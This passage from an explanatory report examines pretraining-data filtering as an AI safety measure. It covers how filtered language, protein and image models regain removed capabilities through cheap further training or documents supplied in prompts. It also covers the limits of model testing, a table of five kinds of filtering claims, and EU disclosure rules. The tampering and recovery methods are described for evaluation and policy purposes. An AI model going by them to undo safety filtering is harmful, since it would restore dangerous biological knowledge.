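Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats. They report that the models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. A model protected only by a technique applied after pretraining quickly returned to the unfiltered level.

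Other tests suggest that recovery is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance in their largest protein model for at most $80 of computing. They estimate that one training run like those in the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is not much of an obstacle to an attacker, but argue that getting good training data may be. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. This obstacle does not help with viral proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. If good data is hard to get, the removed documents are also sensitive, because a filter that works well collects the ones an attacker would want. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they removed.

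Glarou and Jaggi tried to make recovery harder by using some of the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

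These figures are hard to compare with the 305 million tokens in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues. To predict medical papers well, a model needs to know their style and vocabulary, which it may pick up quickly, whereas exam questions test particular facts. A developer who calls a model resistant to tampering should say which measure did not recover.

Further training on harmless data can also undo some of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues trained their image models further on about 3,100 images, none of them classified as unsafe. The share of unsafe outputs from the model first trained on a fully filtered collection rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the model more capable and its images more realistic in general. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered language models further on ordinary Wikipedia text,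 the models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve.

Users can also supply the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but when given the abstracts, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Another safety technique prevented models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers also trained the models on biology papers.

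A person who can find the right paper does not need a model to repeat simple facts from it, but a model might still help by explaining or combining several papers. A company that keeps its model's weights private can limit both further training and access to sensitive databases.

### Is it enough to test the model?

A developer who wants a safe model has a good case for skipping the corpus estimate and testing the model directly. The genome model could classify viruses even though it had no viral training data, and image models trained on filtered data still produced unsafe pictures. In both cases, only a test of the model could reveal the problem.

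But a test shows only the behaviour it elicits. With ordinary prompts, every image model that Friedrich and colleagues trained produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, whatever its training data. A developer who used only those prompts would have concluded that filtering made no difference. The models differed only on prompts chosen to elicit unsafe images. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that their attacks give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

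Better tests try to recover the capability. Roland and colleagues train each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject before measuring what it can do. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also examines a genome model's internal layers for information that its outputs might not reveal. But Maiwald and colleagues say their own tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

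Thorough tests of a model are stronger evidence than any corpus estimate that the model lacks a capability. An estimate is still useful because the developer can make it before paying for training, and because it applies to every model trained on the same data. It can also give reason to doubt a test result. If an audit implies that 300,000 harmful documents remain, a larger model trained on the same corpus might have dangerous knowledge even if a small model shows none.

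### Five kinds of claim

Statements about filtering range from a description of what a developer did to a conclusion about what the model cannot do.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A filter was applied | The definition, method and threshold, the datasets covered and the amount removed | The filter may have missed most harmful documents |
| The filter scored well on a benchmark | Recall and false positive rate, and where the test documents came from | The error rates may not hold for the corpus |
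| The residual is about a given size | An estimate with its uncertainty, based on labels from the corpus or a stated assumption about how it differs from the test set | The assumption may be false, or the labels too few |
| The residual is below a given size | A random sample of the final training data, the number of harmful documents found, the confidence level and a minimum recall for the labellers | The definition may miss the hazard, or the bound may be too high to prevent it |
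| The model lacks a capability | Tests of the finished model with strong prompts, further training and supplied documents, ideally beside an unfiltered model | A better attack may succeed |

Strong evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A developer could prove that very little harmful content remains in a training corpus, and the model trained on it could still be dangerous. A developer could also show that a model lacks a capability without knowing what its corpus contains.

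### What developers disclose and what rules require

Most public statements make only the first kind of claim. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited documents from several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, that mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what the developer removed, how, how much, or how it judged success. O'Brien and colleagues cite the model card for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS as an example. They suggest that companies keep such details private because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Friedrich and colleagues similarly describe many providers of image generators as opaque about their safety measures.

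Developers of biological models tend to state more specifically what they filtered out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can check such definitions more easily than "harmful content", because biologists already classify sequences by the organism they come from. ESM3-open's developers also showed that filtering made the model substantially worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins.

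*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open multimodal model, makes a claim of the fifth kind. It says that neither the candidate models nor versions altered so that they would not refuse requests gave useful information about dual-use and military topics in the cases tested. Testing the altered versions makes this claim stronger than one based on refusals, but it still covers only the selected cases.

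European rules require model providers to describe their filtering, but not to measure what remains. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), providers of general-purpose models must document how they curated their training data, including any cleaning and filtering, and regulators can request this documentation. The European Commission's template for public summaries of training data (2025) includes a general description of measures to remove illegal content.

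The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes further for models that could pose systemic risks. It lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure, and expects safety measures to withstand attacks such as further training. This expectation concerns the fifth premise more than the second. A developer could satisfy all three texts on filtering without labelling any retained documents.
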